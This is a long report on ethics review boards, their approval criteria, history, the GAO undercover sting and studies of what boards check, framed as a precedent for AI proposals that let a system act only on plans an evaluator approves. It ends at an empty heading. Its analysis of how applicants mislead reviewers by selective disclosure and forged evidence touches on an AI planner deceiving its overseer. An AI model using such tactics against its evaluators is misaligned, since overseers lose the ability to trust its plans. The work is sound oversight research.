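# Ethics review boards as a precedent for judging plans by approval

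## Ethics review boards and the idea of approving plans before they are carried out

An ethics review board is a committee that must approve research on people before the research begins. The United States calls such a committee an institutional review board, or IRB. The United Kingdom and much of the rest of the world call it a research ethics committee, or REC. The applicant, who may be a researcher, a company or a hospital, writes a plan, called the protocol, describing what the study will do, to whom and why. The board reads the protocol and other papers, such as the consent form, and decides whether the study may go ahead. Such research takes place on a large scale. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote for Congress, counted more than 21,000 registered clinical studies recruiting people in the United States on a single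 day in October 2022.

Ethics review boards also interest people in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. One proposal in that field is to let a capable system act only on plans that an evaluator has approved as morally acceptable. Boards have worked under a similar rule for about half a century. Their applicants are human, want approval, and usually know more about the study than the board does.

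### Who sits on a board and what it may do

GAO put the number of US boards at about 2,300, run by about 1,800 organisations. Most boards belong to universities, and others belong to hospitals, private bodies such as research foundations, or government agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs. Independent boards do not belong to any organisation that conducts or sponsors research, and many are companies that charge a fee for each review. Independent boards reviewed 25 percent of US research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021.

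The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires a board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. They must include at least one scientist, at least one non-scientist, and at least one person with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. UK committees are larger, with up to 18 members, at least a third of them lay people.

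A US board can approve a protocol, require changes, or refuse it, and can later suspend or end its approval. The institution's officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has refused. So the board has a veto, but it cannot order anyone to do research.

The full board must meet to review studies above "minimal risk", meaning more risk than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in a routine examination. A majority of members must be present, including at least one non-scientist. A single experienced member can review many lower-risk studies through expedited review, and some categories, such as certain anonymous surveys, are exempt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020) and the section just before it, a lone reviewer may approve a study, but only a meeting of the board can refuse one.

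### What a board must find before it approves

The US criteria stand in section 46.111 of title 45 of the federal code, usually written 45 CFR 46.111. In plain words, the board must find that:

- the study keeps risks to its subjects as low as a sound design allows, where possible by using procedures that the subjects are undergoing anyway for their own care;
- the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study should yield;
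- the selection of subjects is fair, given the purpose and setting of the research;
- the researchers will seek informed consent from each subject or the subject's legal representative;
- they will document that consent, or have proper grounds for not doing so;
- where appropriate, the plan provides for watching the incoming data to keep subjects safe;
- where appropriate, it protects privacy and keeps data confidential;
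- the study has extra safeguards if some subjects, such as children or prisoners, are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence.

All of these criteria must be met. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has its own nearly identical list. The version in FindLaw's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* adds a separate set of conditions for studies on children.

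Two features of the list matter for any comparison with moral judgement in general. First, its key words are "reasonable", "equitable" and "adequate", and the regulation contains no scale for them. Second, under the same section, boards must leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces, such as effects on public policy. A board that follows the rule therefore judges whether a study treats its subjects acceptably. Its remit largely excludes whether the study will make the world better, except so far as the value of the knowledge helps to justify the risks.

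### How prior review came about

In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The paper described 22 studies, many from leading institutions, in which researchers had put patients at risk, often apparently without their knowledge. In some, doctors withheld a treatment known to work; in one, they injected live cancer cells into hospital patients. Beecher thought the most reliable safeguard was a conscientious and well-informed investigator, and he did not conclude that committees should vet protocols. But that same year the US Public Health Service told institutions holding its grants to have a committee review research on people in advance.

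Review became a legal requirement because of a scandal over the Public Health Service's own research. In 1932 the Service began a study at Tuskegee, Alabama, to record the natural course of syphilis in hundreds of African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but GAO recounts that the researchers did not offer it to the men with the disease until an Associated Press article exposed the study in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions seeking federal health funding for research on people to set up a review board and created a national commission to work out the ethical principles behind the rules.

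The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles. Respect for persons means honouring people's own decisions and protecting those less able to decide. Beneficence means avoiding harm and, where risk remains, maximising benefits and minimising harms. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers do not keep using the people who are easiest to recruit. The report applies these principles through informed consent, the weighing of risks and benefits, and the fair selection of subjects, which still form the core of the approval criteria.

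In 1981 the FDA required board review for trials of the products it regulates, which extended the requirement to privately funded drug research. In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the Common Rule, a shared set of requirements for research that the federal government conducts or supports. Fifteen other agencies joined it at the time (Federal Register, 2024).

Enforcement was light until the late 1990s. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that campaigns for letting researchers choose their board, federal officials suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities between 1998 and 2002, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, after several deaths and scandals. Inspectors mainly checked whether boards had documented each step properly, and universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff. Drawing on the sociologist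 Sarah Babb, IFP concludes that many boards came to protect their institution's funding more than the people in its studies. This conclusion suits IFP's case for reform, but the incentive is plain enough, because inspectors could find a missing signature but usually not a poor moral judgement.

In other countries, prior review came through the medical profession. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, its statement of ethical principles for research on people, in 1964. The first version did not mention committees. The 1975 revision called for researchers to send their protocol to an independent committee for "consideration, comment and guidance", and approval was added only in 2000. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians recommended in 1967 that hospitals have a group of doctors review research, and the health ministry passed on the advice in 1968. The committees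 had no statutory basis until regulations of 2004 made a favourable opinion from one of them a legal condition for starting a drug trial.

### The rules in late 2026

The current version of the Common Rule dates from 2017. *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2017) said the purpose was to protect subjects better and reduce "burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators". The revised rule exempted more kinds of research, ended periodic re-review for certain minimal-risk studies, and moved the key facts to the front of the consent document. Most of it took effect in January 2019, a year later than planned. In January 2020, it began requiring federally supported studies at several institutions to use a single board.

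HHS now wants to go further in the same direction. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says it "is considering revising" the Common Rule, for example to clarify terminology, widen exemptions for certain low-risk research, and allow more flexibility over trivial changes to a protocol. The plan is listed as RIN 0937-AA16 in the government's agenda of coming regulations. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), which the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities made for its members, places it at the proposed-rule stage, when an agency prepares a draft for public comment.

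The draft's contents are less certain than some of the reaction to it suggests. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, quotes the agenda entry's promise of "a more risk-based application" of the requirements and reports that HHS also plans to redefine "undue influence". Gill treats this as an attack on consent, though on 20 September the department had yet to publish its proposal. Blizovsky (2026), in a Hebrew article on the planned easing of oversight, is more careful, noting that the agenda entry is a statement of intent without the wording of the new exemptions, and that nothing in it shows that consent will disappear or that all clinical trials will escape review. Under the changes described in the entry, some studies would get less oversight, and institutions might apply the changes differently.

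The FDA also proposed in 2022 to bring its rules closer to the revised Common Rule. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a law firm's summary of a federal plan to speed up clinical trials, still describes a single-board requirement for FDA-regulated research as a potential rulemaking. None of this has yet changed the approval criteria. In mid-July 2026, *Criteria for IRB approval of research* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, still required research to meet all of them.

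### Approval gates, and whether judging is easier than planning

An approval gate is a rule that nobody may carry out a plan until an evaluator has approved it. The Common Rule sets a fairly strict approval gate. According to draft guidance from HHS and the FDA, researchers may not even change an approved study without going back to the board, unless the change removes an immediate danger to subjects.

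Approval-based moral verification treats an evaluator's approval of a described plan as the test of whether the plan is morally acceptable. This is a stronger idea than requiring approval before a plan is carried out. Someone can favour that requirement without accepting the stronger idea, because it slows people down, leaves a paper trail and may deter applicants with something to hide. These effects could be worth having even if the verdicts were mediocre. Approval-based moral verification needs the verdicts to be right, or at least right where a mistake would be grave.

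The main reason to hope that evaluators could judge plans they could not have devised is that judging an answer is often much easier than finding one. Factorisation is a clear example. Most people need some minutes of trial and error to find the two primes that multiply to 8,051, but they can check 83 and 97 with one multiplication. The gap is enormous for bigger numbers. In 2020 six researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on one processor core, and any laptop can check their result in a fraction of a second. The checker need not be clever, know how the researchers did it, or trust them. If plans were this easy to check, a modest evaluator could supervise a far more capable planner.

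Reviewing a plan differs from checking a factorization in two ways that matter here. The two primes are the entire answer, so the person who supplies them has nothing left to conceal, while a protocol describes something that has not happened yet, and its author decides what goes into it. Two careful boards can also read the same protocol and disagree about whether a risk is "reasonable" without either making a mistake, whereas everyone who multiplies the primes correctly gets the same product.

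A bad approval is also harder to detect than a wrong factor of a number, which fails as soon as it is checked. The harm may come years later, or affect so few people that nobody traces it back to the approval, which leaves evaluators little to learn from. GAO found that neither the FDA nor the HHS office that oversees boards had worked out how to assess whether review protects people, partly because they lacked validated measures.

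Approving a plan is also harder to justify than refusing one. A board needs to find only one serious flaw to refuse a plan, but to approve it with good reason, the board needs grounds for thinking that no serious flaw exists, including any its members have not thought of. Spotting a subtle danger in a gene-therapy trial may take as much knowledge as designing the trial.

It is still reasonable to hope that reviewers will catch bad plans. Many bad plans look bad as soon as someone states them plainly, and people who could never have devised a study can often see what is wrong with it. Newspaper readers in 1972 needed no medical training to condemn the Tuskegee study. Yet in 1969 a government panel made up mostly of doctors had considered the same study and let it go on, without exercising the judgment those readers later showed.

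### Why boards are a fair comparison

Ethics review has the same structure as the AI proposal. One party devises a plan, another judges a description of it, and the plan can go ahead only if it is approved. The judge usually knows less about the plan than its author and did not take part in making it. The author benefits from approval, sometimes greatly, and can learn over many applications what boards like to read. Boards can also err through a false approval, which lets through a plan they should have refused or changed, or a false refusal, which stops a plan that should have gone ahead or delays it with serious consequences.

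The comparison is most useful when made step by step, because review can fail in a different way at each step. The first step is the file the board receives and how much of it anyone checks. Members then reach a verdict, and another board might reach a different one on the same file. Applicants can influence the outcome by describing a project so that it seems to need little or no review, by choosing their words about its purpose, benefits and risks, and in some cases by picking the board. After approval, the study runs mostly out of the board's sight. The results to consider are the harmful studies that boards approved and the worthwhile ones that they stopped or delayed. An AI system in the applicant's place would go through the same steps, though the weak points might differ.

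## What a board is given to read, and what it checks

Board members judge a study from a file, and the applicant's side writes or supplies nearly everything in it. For a drug trial, the main documents are these:

- The applicant or the sponsor (the company or body behind the trial) writes the protocol. Members can judge whether the plan makes sense. For facts such as the outcome of earlier tests, they have the applicant's word unless they ask for more.
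- The applicant also drafts the consent form, which explains the study to people who may join it. Members can check its wording thoroughly, because subjects will read the same text. They cannot tell from the form alone whether the list of risks is complete.
- The investigator's brochure is the sponsor's summary of what is known about a drug, from animal experiments to earlier trials. National drug regulators receive it too, and can ask for the full study reports behind it.
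- Researchers supply their own CVs and medical licences. The authority that issued a licence could confirm it, but someone has to ask.

Boards have often given the consent form most of their attention. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009), testimony to Congress by the head of GAO's special investigations, cites a 1996 GAO finding that some boards spent only a minute or two on each review, often mostly on the consent form. Even a clearly written form can leave out a serious risk. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug after 22 days of fever, a racing heartbeat and other symptoms. The drug's warning label already listed some of these side effects, but the board had not made sure the researchers told subjects about them.

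### The animal evidence in the brochure

Boards that review early drug trials depend heavily on the investigator's brochure. Researchers mainly look for a safe dose in phase I and for the first signs that the drug works in phase II, so the case that patients might benefit rests largely on animal experiments. The international guideline on good clinical practice calls for a brochure that is "objective, balanced, and non-promotional", so that a doctor can weigh the risks and benefits independently.

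*Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures* (Wieschowski, Chin and colleagues, 2018) examined what boards receive. Hospitals keep brochures confidential, so the researchers personally approached the chairs of six German boards, and three agreed. One board shared all 97 of its brochures for early trials approved between 2010 and 2016, and the other two each shared their six most recent. The 109 brochures contained 708 animal studies of whether a drug worked, although 18 brochures had none.

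The researchers looked for standard precautions against bias. Randomisation leaves to chance which animals get the drug. Blinding means the person measuring the results does not know which animals got it. A sample-size calculation shows in advance how many animals an experiment needs. Without such precautions, a hopeful researcher can easily find an effect that is not there. Sponsors mentioned randomisation for 4 percent of the studies, and never mentioned blinding or a sample-size calculation. Where they gave group sizes, the median was eight animals.

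For 89 percent of the studies, sponsors cited no published report, so a board member had nowhere to look up the details. For the other 80 studies, Wieschowski and colleagues compared the brochures with the published papers. The brochures gave the number of animals for 10 percent of these studies, while the papers gave it for 91 percent. For randomisation, the figures were 1 percent and 28 percent. Sponsors had therefore left some existing information out of the brochures. A board that has only the brochure cannot tell whether a missing detail means the experiment was careless or the summary was incomplete.

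Ninety percent of the studies showed an effect, 6 percent showed none, and the rest were unclear. Sponsors may have left out the failures, or small experiments without blinding may have made drugs look more effective than they were. Wieschowski and colleagues doubt a third explanation, that only drugs with consistent success in animals reached human trials. Developers need some experiments that show no effect, for example to learn at what dose a drug stops working.

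The sample was not random and contained only trials that boards had approved. Earlier trials had already tested most of the drugs in people, so animal studies were not the only evidence. But sponsors send the same brochures to Germany's drug regulator, so these three boards probably did not have unusually low standards.

Later work found similar gaps. Sievers and colleagues reported a lack of information about animal safety studies, in a paper discussed by Rissmann and Zuiker (2021) in *Commentary on "Investigator brochures for phase I/II trials lack information"*. *Translatability of preclinical to early clinical tolerable and pharmacologically active dose ranges* assessed brochures for drugs that act on the nervous system. It found no justification of the animal model and no information on randomisation or blinding in the brochures for two cannabinoid drugs and an orexin blocker, for example.

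### Who checks the brochure

Haslberger, Schorr and colleagues (2023), in *Preclinical efficacy in investigator's brochures*, interviewed 27 people, including regulators, industry representatives, researchers and members of research ethics committees. Their answers suggest that each group leaves much of the checking to another. The industry representatives assumed that regulators compare the brochure with the full study reports. The regulators said they could do this, but their deadlines allow it only when something looks wrong, and otherwise they rely on the applicant's conclusions. In the past they had also trusted the data, reasoning that a sponsor would not go ahead with a drug on weak evidence.

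Committee members can ask for the full reports too, but most concentrate on the protocol. Among those interviewed, only the pharmacologists and pharmacists said they reviewed the brochure, and some interviewees thought this was too much responsibility for one member. Some pharmacologists and committee members had never considered that unfavourable studies might be missing. *Ethics of Early Clinical Trials of Bio-Artificial Organs* reports that the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman, a co-author of the German study, has argued that regulators in turn leave ethics committees to decide whether the risks are reasonable.

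Sponsors have a reason to assess their drugs honestly, since a drug that fails in a late trial costs far more than one they drop early. Several interviewees trusted this incentive. Others pointed out that a company preparing for a sale or a stock-market listing can gain from making its drugs look promising. Some added that companies do not use the brochure to make their own decisions, and may see it mainly as a regulatory requirement.

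A sponsor who discloses more may even reduce its chances of approval. One regulator told Haslberger and colleagues that a brochure with more negative studies than usual could count as a red flag and stop research that might otherwise have gone ahead. Another said that including too many studies could look like an attempt to bury something. Reviewers learn what a normal brochure looks like from the ones they receive. If most sponsors select favorable evidence, a full account of an equally good drug will look worse than average.

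Interviewees suggested two main remedies. Sponsors could list every animal study in a standard table, with the precautions taken in each. They could also register animal experiments before starting them, so that reviewers could see which results were missing. Critics replied that reviewers and small companies are already overstretched, that extra requirements could slow new drugs, and that animal experiments are poor predictors of benefit in humans. They also said that first trials in humans have generally been safe.

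That safety record offers some reassurance about hidden dangers. It is less relevant to evidence that a drug works, because subjects who take a drug with almost no chance of working accept risks and discomfort for very little. Haslberger and colleagues found that neither the FDA nor the European Medicines Agency had official guidance on judging the rigour of such experiments. The researchers recruited some interviewees through their own network, so the interviewees' opinions may not be typical. Their accounts of what they themselves check are better evidence, particularly when those accounts reflect badly on their own profession.

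### What Swiss applicants left out

A much larger study of application files comes from animal research. Each animal experiment in Switzerland needs a license from the cantonal authorities, who weigh the harm to the animals against the expected gain in knowledge. Like ethics review boards, these authorities decide from an applicant's written plan, though they are not boards in this report's sense.

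Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues (2016), in *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence*, examined 1,277 applications that the authorities had approved in 2008, 2010 and 2012. They looked for seven precautions against bias:

- randomisation;
- concealing which group the next animal will join;
- blinding when measuring results;
- a sample-size calculation;
- rules for including and excluding animals;
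- a main outcome chosen in advance;
- a plan for the statistical analysis.

On average, applicants described fewer than one of the seven. They described none in 56 percent of the applications, and no application described all seven. The most common was the main outcome, at 18 percent. Randomisation appeared in 13 percent, blinding in 3 percent and a statistical plan in 2 percent.

The application form explicitly called for three of these seven items: the outcomes, the sample-size calculation and the statistical plan. If the authorities had insisted on them, every application would have contained at least those three. Applicants were much more thorough on six other required items, such as the number of animals and what would happen to them afterwards, for which the median application was 80 percent complete. Applicants may have learned which omissions would delay a licence.

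Vogt and colleagues concluded that the authorities relied on "implicit confidence rather than explicit evidence of scientific rigor". That confidence may be partly justified. In a separate survey by the same group, Swiss researchers reported using the precautions more often than published papers suggest, though their use still left considerable room for improvement. Vogt's group also examined 50 papers from the approved experiments and found that 46 percent mentioned none of the seven precautions. Applications that described more precautions tended to lead to papers that did so too, but the correlation was weak (0.34, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

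The law requires the licensing authorities to weigh harm against knowledge, and a badly designed experiment may yield no knowledge. This weakens one possible defence of the authorities, that they should look after the animals and leave scientific quality to other scientists. The defence is also weakened because, according to Vogt and colleagues, most applications from the private sector had not gone through scientific peer review.

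Switzerland has since expanded its form. In *Licence application to perform animal experiments* (2020), the federal veterinary office (FSVO) tells applicants to consider all seven precautions when describing their design. Applicants must also state whether an expert in biostatistics has verified the design and analysis. If they cannot show that their method suits its purpose, the experiment must not go ahead. The Swiss Academies (2022) updated their guidance for applicants to match the revised form. An authority can now spot a missing precaution more easily, but it still has only the applicant's word that the researchers will take the precautions described, or that the expert has checked the plan.

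### The undercover test of 2008–09

Most of these gaps came from genuine applicants, but GAO tested what would happen if an applicant lied outright. Its investigators ran an undercover operation from January 2008 to March 2009 at the request of a U.S. House committee. According to Kutz, they communicated only by fax and over the internet, so nobody could question them in person or visit their premises.

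The investigators set up a medical device company whose only address was a mailbox. Its product, Adhesiabloc, was a gel for surgeons to use inside women's bodies to help healing after an operation. Katsnelson reports in *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* that they based it on a real product the FDA had withdrawn from the market because of harmful effects. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators wrote a protocol using information from the internet, left parts of it deliberately vague, and forged a CV and a medical licence for an invented researcher.

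They then searched online for independent boards and chose three that required relatively little initial paperwork. One of them, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, approved the study.

Coast's approval depended on a single lie. Before testing a significant-risk device on people, a company normally needs permission from the FDA as well as a board. The investigators told Coast that the FDA had already cleared Adhesiabloc for sale because it was substantially equivalent to a product on the market. This made the device look safer and convinced Coast that it did not need to assess the risk any further, so members never had to ask how dangerous the device was. Coast's minutes contain the words "risk assessment is not required" and describe the device as "probably very safe". All seven members voted to approve. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance.

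Coast mainly asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. The investigators rewrote the form using medical information from the internet. The protocol mentioned animal tests that had never taken place, but Coast did not ask to see the results. Coast advertised fast reviews and a "triple check" for quality, and it had approved drug trials for major pharmaceutical companies.

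### Evidence that is costly to fake

The other two boards sent back detailed questions. One asked for the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions, and asked about the timing and locations of the study. The investigators had no medical expertise and decided they could not invent convincing answers, so they withdrew the protocol.

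When GAO later contacted these boards, the manager of one said she had worried about infection and even sepsis, and someone there called the protocol a "piece of junk". The other board had voted unanimously to reject the study, and a member who had served on that board for 15 years called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

None of the three boards questioned whether the CV and the licence were genuine. When Coast asked for proof that the researcher was licensed, the investigators forged a Virginia medical licence, according to Coast's account in Medical Device Daily (2009), and Coast accepted it. The two stricter boards did not realise that the company was fake either. "No one caught the fact that it was a bogus study," Kutz said in Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

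The stricter boards succeeded because they asked for evidence that was hard to fake. Anyone with a printer and some knowledge of how a state numbers its licences can produce a passable fake licence. To fake a set of animal results, a forger must invent measurements that agree with one another, with the supposed surgery and with what specialists know about healing. A company that has done the experiment only has to attach its report. Asking for such results can expose a dishonest applicant even if the board suspects nothing, and these two boards asked only because they wanted to know whether the device was safe.

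How much protection this gives depends on the forger's skill. GAO's investigators were amateurs in medicine, but a dishonest company with its own surgeons and statisticians could have written a plausible report on animal tests, and a board that read only the report might have believed it.

Boards' checks are more reliable when they use a source the applicant does not control, such as the FDA's database, a state licensing authority or the study site itself. Marjorie Speers, who headed a body that accredits research oversight programmes, told Relias Media that the independent boards it had accredited check researchers' credentials and that some visit study sites. She said university and hospital boards generally assume that their own colleagues are qualified.

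### The invented board and the federal assurance

An outside record is only useful if whoever keeps it has checked the entries. GAO investigators also tested this by inventing a board called Maryland Hause and registering it with HHS through an online form. At a hearing reported by Medical Device Daily, the committee's chairman revealed that the board's president was a three-legged dog named Trooper. HHS issued a registration number and listed the board in its public directory.

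The investigators next applied for a federal assurance for their device company. An assurance is an organisation's formal promise to HHS to follow the rules on research with people, required before it can receive federal money for such research. The company named Maryland Hause as the board that would review its studies. HHS approved the application, although the regulations required it to consider whether the board was adequate.

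HHS officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information in such applications was true. Three employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, or roughly ten files each per working day. The officials also said that further checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff, and that false information would probably come to light when an organisation applied for federal funding.

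But the assurance was useful to the fake company even without federal funding. HHS had accepted the company's claim without verifying it, and the board supporting the claim was also invented by the investigators. The investigators put the assurance number on the company's website. Representatives of one of the boards that turned down the study said the number had given the company credibility, because they took it as a sign that HHS recognised the company.

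Maryland Hause also attracted real business. The investigators advertised it in newspapers and online as "HHS approved", with the slogan "Fast Approval!" Five companies made enquiries. A sixth sent a real protocol and asked the board to approve one of the company's clinics as an extra site for ongoing trials involving invasive surgery. The trials were privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, so Maryland Hause could have approved the site without registering with any federal agency. GAO told the company that it could not help, and destroyed the documents.

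From July 2009, new rules required boards that review FDA-regulated research to register, and required all registered boards to supply more information. Maryland Hause had registered without difficulty, so registration alone would not have stopped it.

### Coast's defence and the limits of the test

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the House committee that the company was the victim of an "elaborate scheme". Medical Device Daily reported that Coast accused GAO of mail and wire fraud, and of breaking Virginia law by forging the licence. Coast said that no real sponsor had ever defrauded it, and that nobody in a trial it reviewed had suffered serious physical harm. Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, the head of another independent board, was partly sympathetic, telling Relias Media that expecting a board to uncover such a scheme would be "a stretch of the imagination", and that the test had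 found "one bad apple" in a system that worked.

Coast had a point about the deception. Boards are not set up to detect fraud, and a real applicant who forged a licence would risk prosecution and the end of a career, risks that GAO's investigators did not face. Wholly fictitious companies are presumably rare. Coast's claim that no real sponsor had defrauded it is less convincing, because a board that does not check its applicants cannot know how many have lied to it. Coast discovered this fraud only about four months after approving the study, when the committee requested documents and Dueber looked into the company.

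Even if every document had been genuine, Coast would still have failed to ask enough about the device itself. In a warning letter summarised in Center for Genetics and Society's *The FDA can't simply "coast" to better oversight*, the FDA faulted Coast for not determining that the risks were as low as possible and reasonable in relation to the benefits. The FDA also said that Coast had made no risk determination for the device.

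Coast at first promised twelve reforms, including background checks on every sponsor, in a press release that Applied Clinical Trials published as *Coast IRB heeds call congress and pledges comprehensive reforms*. In April 2009, Coast announced that it would close. It had about 300 active trials to transfer to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* (2009).

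GAO's test cannot show how often boards approve bad studies. It used one invented device and three independent boards, chosen because they required little paperwork. None had accreditation from Speers's organisation. A random sample of boards might well have done better, but a dishonest applicant would also choose boards selectively. Speers thought some university and hospital boards could have made the same mistake as Coast.

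The three boards may also have received different files. Kutz described the false claim of FDA clearance only in connection with Coast. If the other two boards did not receive it, they had more reason to examine the device's risks, and part of the difference between the verdicts may come from the files rather than the boards.

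## How boards reach a verdict, and how far they agree

GAO's three boards reached different verdicts, but they may have reviewed different files. Other researchers have given identical protocols to many boards, and a few have sat in on meetings to see how members decide.

### From the office to the vote

In its annual report for 2023–24, the Health Research Authority (HRA), which coordinates research ethics committees in England, counted 64 committees with 883 volunteer members. A full review there goes roughly like this:

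1. Staff check the application. Since December 2023 they have also compared the information sheets for participants with a set of quality standards.
2. Members read the file before the meeting. One or two of them act as lead reviewers, who study it most closely and open the discussion.
3. The committee discusses the study in private and agrees on its questions.
4. The applicant joins the meeting, answers the questions and leaves.
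5. Members settle on an opinion, normally by consensus. A favourable opinion lets the study go ahead, sometimes with small conditions. A provisional opinion means that the committee wants changes or more information first. An unfavourable opinion is a refusal.
6. The committee's manager sends the applicant a letter based on the minutes, and deals with the reply together with the chair.

*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes four-hour meetings with about six applications, which leaves about 45 minutes for each study. By 2023–24 the HRA was scheduling four or five applications per meeting.

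US boards work in a similar way, but their procedures vary. National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises a survey of 61 institutions from the mid-1970s. Half the boards assigned each proposal to particular members for close reading, and half took formal votes. Two-thirds accepted a majority decision, while a quarter required unanimity. American applicants seldom meet the board. National Academies staff looked at 47 university websites in the winter of 2002–03 and found a notice that researchers could attend board meetings on only 15 percent of them.

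Board members rarely end up divided. At one American teaching hospital in the early 1980s, the board was unanimous in 97 percent of cases. This is weak evidence that its verdicts were right, because members' opinions are not independent. Members hear one another before they decide, and most rely on a colleague who has read the file more closely.

### What members talk about

Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading US medical centres. They also read each application and noted which relevant official approval criteria the applicant had not adequately addressed, then checked the transcripts to see whether anyone on the board had raised them.

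Board members often skipped issues relevant to the study under review. They did not compare risks with benefits in 52 of the 91 reviews that called for it (57 percent). They did not discuss the fair selection of subjects in 31 of 52 reviews, or the monitoring of safety data in 32 of 59. They more often discussed keeping risks low, which they left out in 17 of 82 reviews, and protecting vulnerable subjects, which they left out in 7 of 55. They discussed consent in 102 of 104 reviews, and in 92 they questioned the consent arrangements or asked for changes.

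The 57 percent is the most worrying of these figures because weighing risks against benefits is the closest thing in the regulations to an overall moral judgement of a study. Some members may have done this silently while reading at home, and the count depends on the researchers' opinion of what an application had left unsettled. But a doubt that nobody voices cannot lead to a request for changes, and the same members discussed consent in nearly every case. Consent forms are easier to discuss because anyone can suggest a clearer sentence, while a member who wants to challenge the balance of risks may need to know the disease, the drug and the alternatives.

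In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz said of the boards' discussions, "They're thoughtful, they're serious," but added that members sometimes failed to cover everything. He suggested that staff could handle matters such as privacy with a checklist, leaving the meeting more time to discuss risk.

The boards' edits to consent forms may not have achieved much either. In the 1970s survey, boards often changed the forms, but the edited versions were on average no more readable or complete than the originals.

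### Paperwork and manners as signs of character

A board approves what a researcher promises to do, but its members usually have no way of watching whether the researcher does it. "We don't know what any researcher's doing, do we?" one committee member told the sociologist Adam Hedgecoe. For *Trust and regulatory organizations* (2012), Hedgecoe observed 33 meetings of three UK committees in 2005–06, given the pseudonyms St. Swithin's, Northmoor and Coastal, and interviewed 31 of their members. He argues there, and at book length in *Trust in the system* (2020), that trust is central to decisions that most accounts treat as impersonal and mechanical.

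Members look for signs of trustworthiness in the paperwork first. The sociologist Laura Stark sat in on US board meetings for her book *Behind Closed Doors* (2011). Hedgecoe cites her finding that members treat how well researchers write as a guide to how well they will explain the study to subjects. Even small spelling mistakes in patient leaflets can matter. Trace and Kolstoe report that when 20 English committees reviewed the same study of sleeping boxes for babies, 12 commented on typing errors, grammar, layout or titles in the information sheet, while only ten commented on the scientific justification.

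Judging applicants by their leaflets makes some sense. Subjects will read the leaflet, so a confusing one is a fault in itself, and an applicant who is careless with a leaflet may also be careless with a dose. But the leaflet is a poor test of honesty, because a dishonest applicant can hire a good writer. One committee member told Hedgecoe that a researcher might be "a complete muppet" at research and still be excellent at filling out forms.

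For that reason, most of the members he interviewed valued meeting applicants in person. They liked researchers who explained themselves clearly and took suggestions well. An applicant who had filled in the form badly could still get a provisional opinion by being open to advice. Arrogance counted against applicants. A Northmoor member remembered two "really cocky" young researchers whose study the committee might otherwise have passed because, though poor, it was not dangerous. The members reasoned that people who were dismissive of a committee would be dismissive of patients too.

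That inference is plausible, but Hedgecoe did not set out to test it, and the committees could not test it because they heard so little about what happened after approval. One member pointed out that a nervous applicant can look evasive and that a spoken assurance is worth nothing. Another described the exercise as assessing someone's personality in five minutes.

### Knowing the applicant

Knowing the applicant influences members more than a five-minute impression does. Members said that it mattered little when an application was straightforward, but a good deal when they had doubts. "I won't ever give the benefit of the doubt to somebody I don't know," said a member at St. Swithin's. That committee drew its expert members and most of its applicants from the same hospital or its satellites.

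Hedgecoe describes two decisions there that had different outcomes. One concerned equipment for monitoring patients during a heart attack. Members worried that researchers setting it up might get in the way of the resuscitation team. The local researcher was an experienced senior nurse, and a member who knew him from intensive care had no concerns about his priorities. But the study would also run at other hospitals, under people the committee had never met. The same member argued that "the study design should remove our need to know the individual involved," and the committee refused the study.

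In the other case, a physiologist wanted to give complex organic molecules to healthy volunteers. A different committee had already refused the study on safety grounds. St. Swithin's, which received applications from this researcher every couple of meetings, approved it with one or two changes. Its members knew of a large body of safety data from his earlier work, far more than would fit into a single application, so their familiarity with his work gave them evidence that the first committee lacked. Yet one member recalled that they used to have similar concerns and had been "worn down" by the number of applications. An outsider cannot easily tell how much of the approval came from the data and how much from fatigue.

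Familiarity can also make a refusal awkward. Edgar and Rothman, in *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond*, point out that the people who dominate US board discussions are colleagues of the applicants and have to keep working with the ones they disappoint. In animal research, some committees took an applicant's reputation or earlier funding as a sign that the study was good and examined it less critically, according to *How Ethics Committees Review Animal Research*, a summary of 12 studies by the animal advocacy group Faunalytics.

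Hedgecoe notes that if board members' trust is misplaced, the harm falls on the research subjects, not on the members. The members therefore have less reason to improve their judgment than a bank does, since a bank loses its own money when it lends to the wrong person.

### Local precedent

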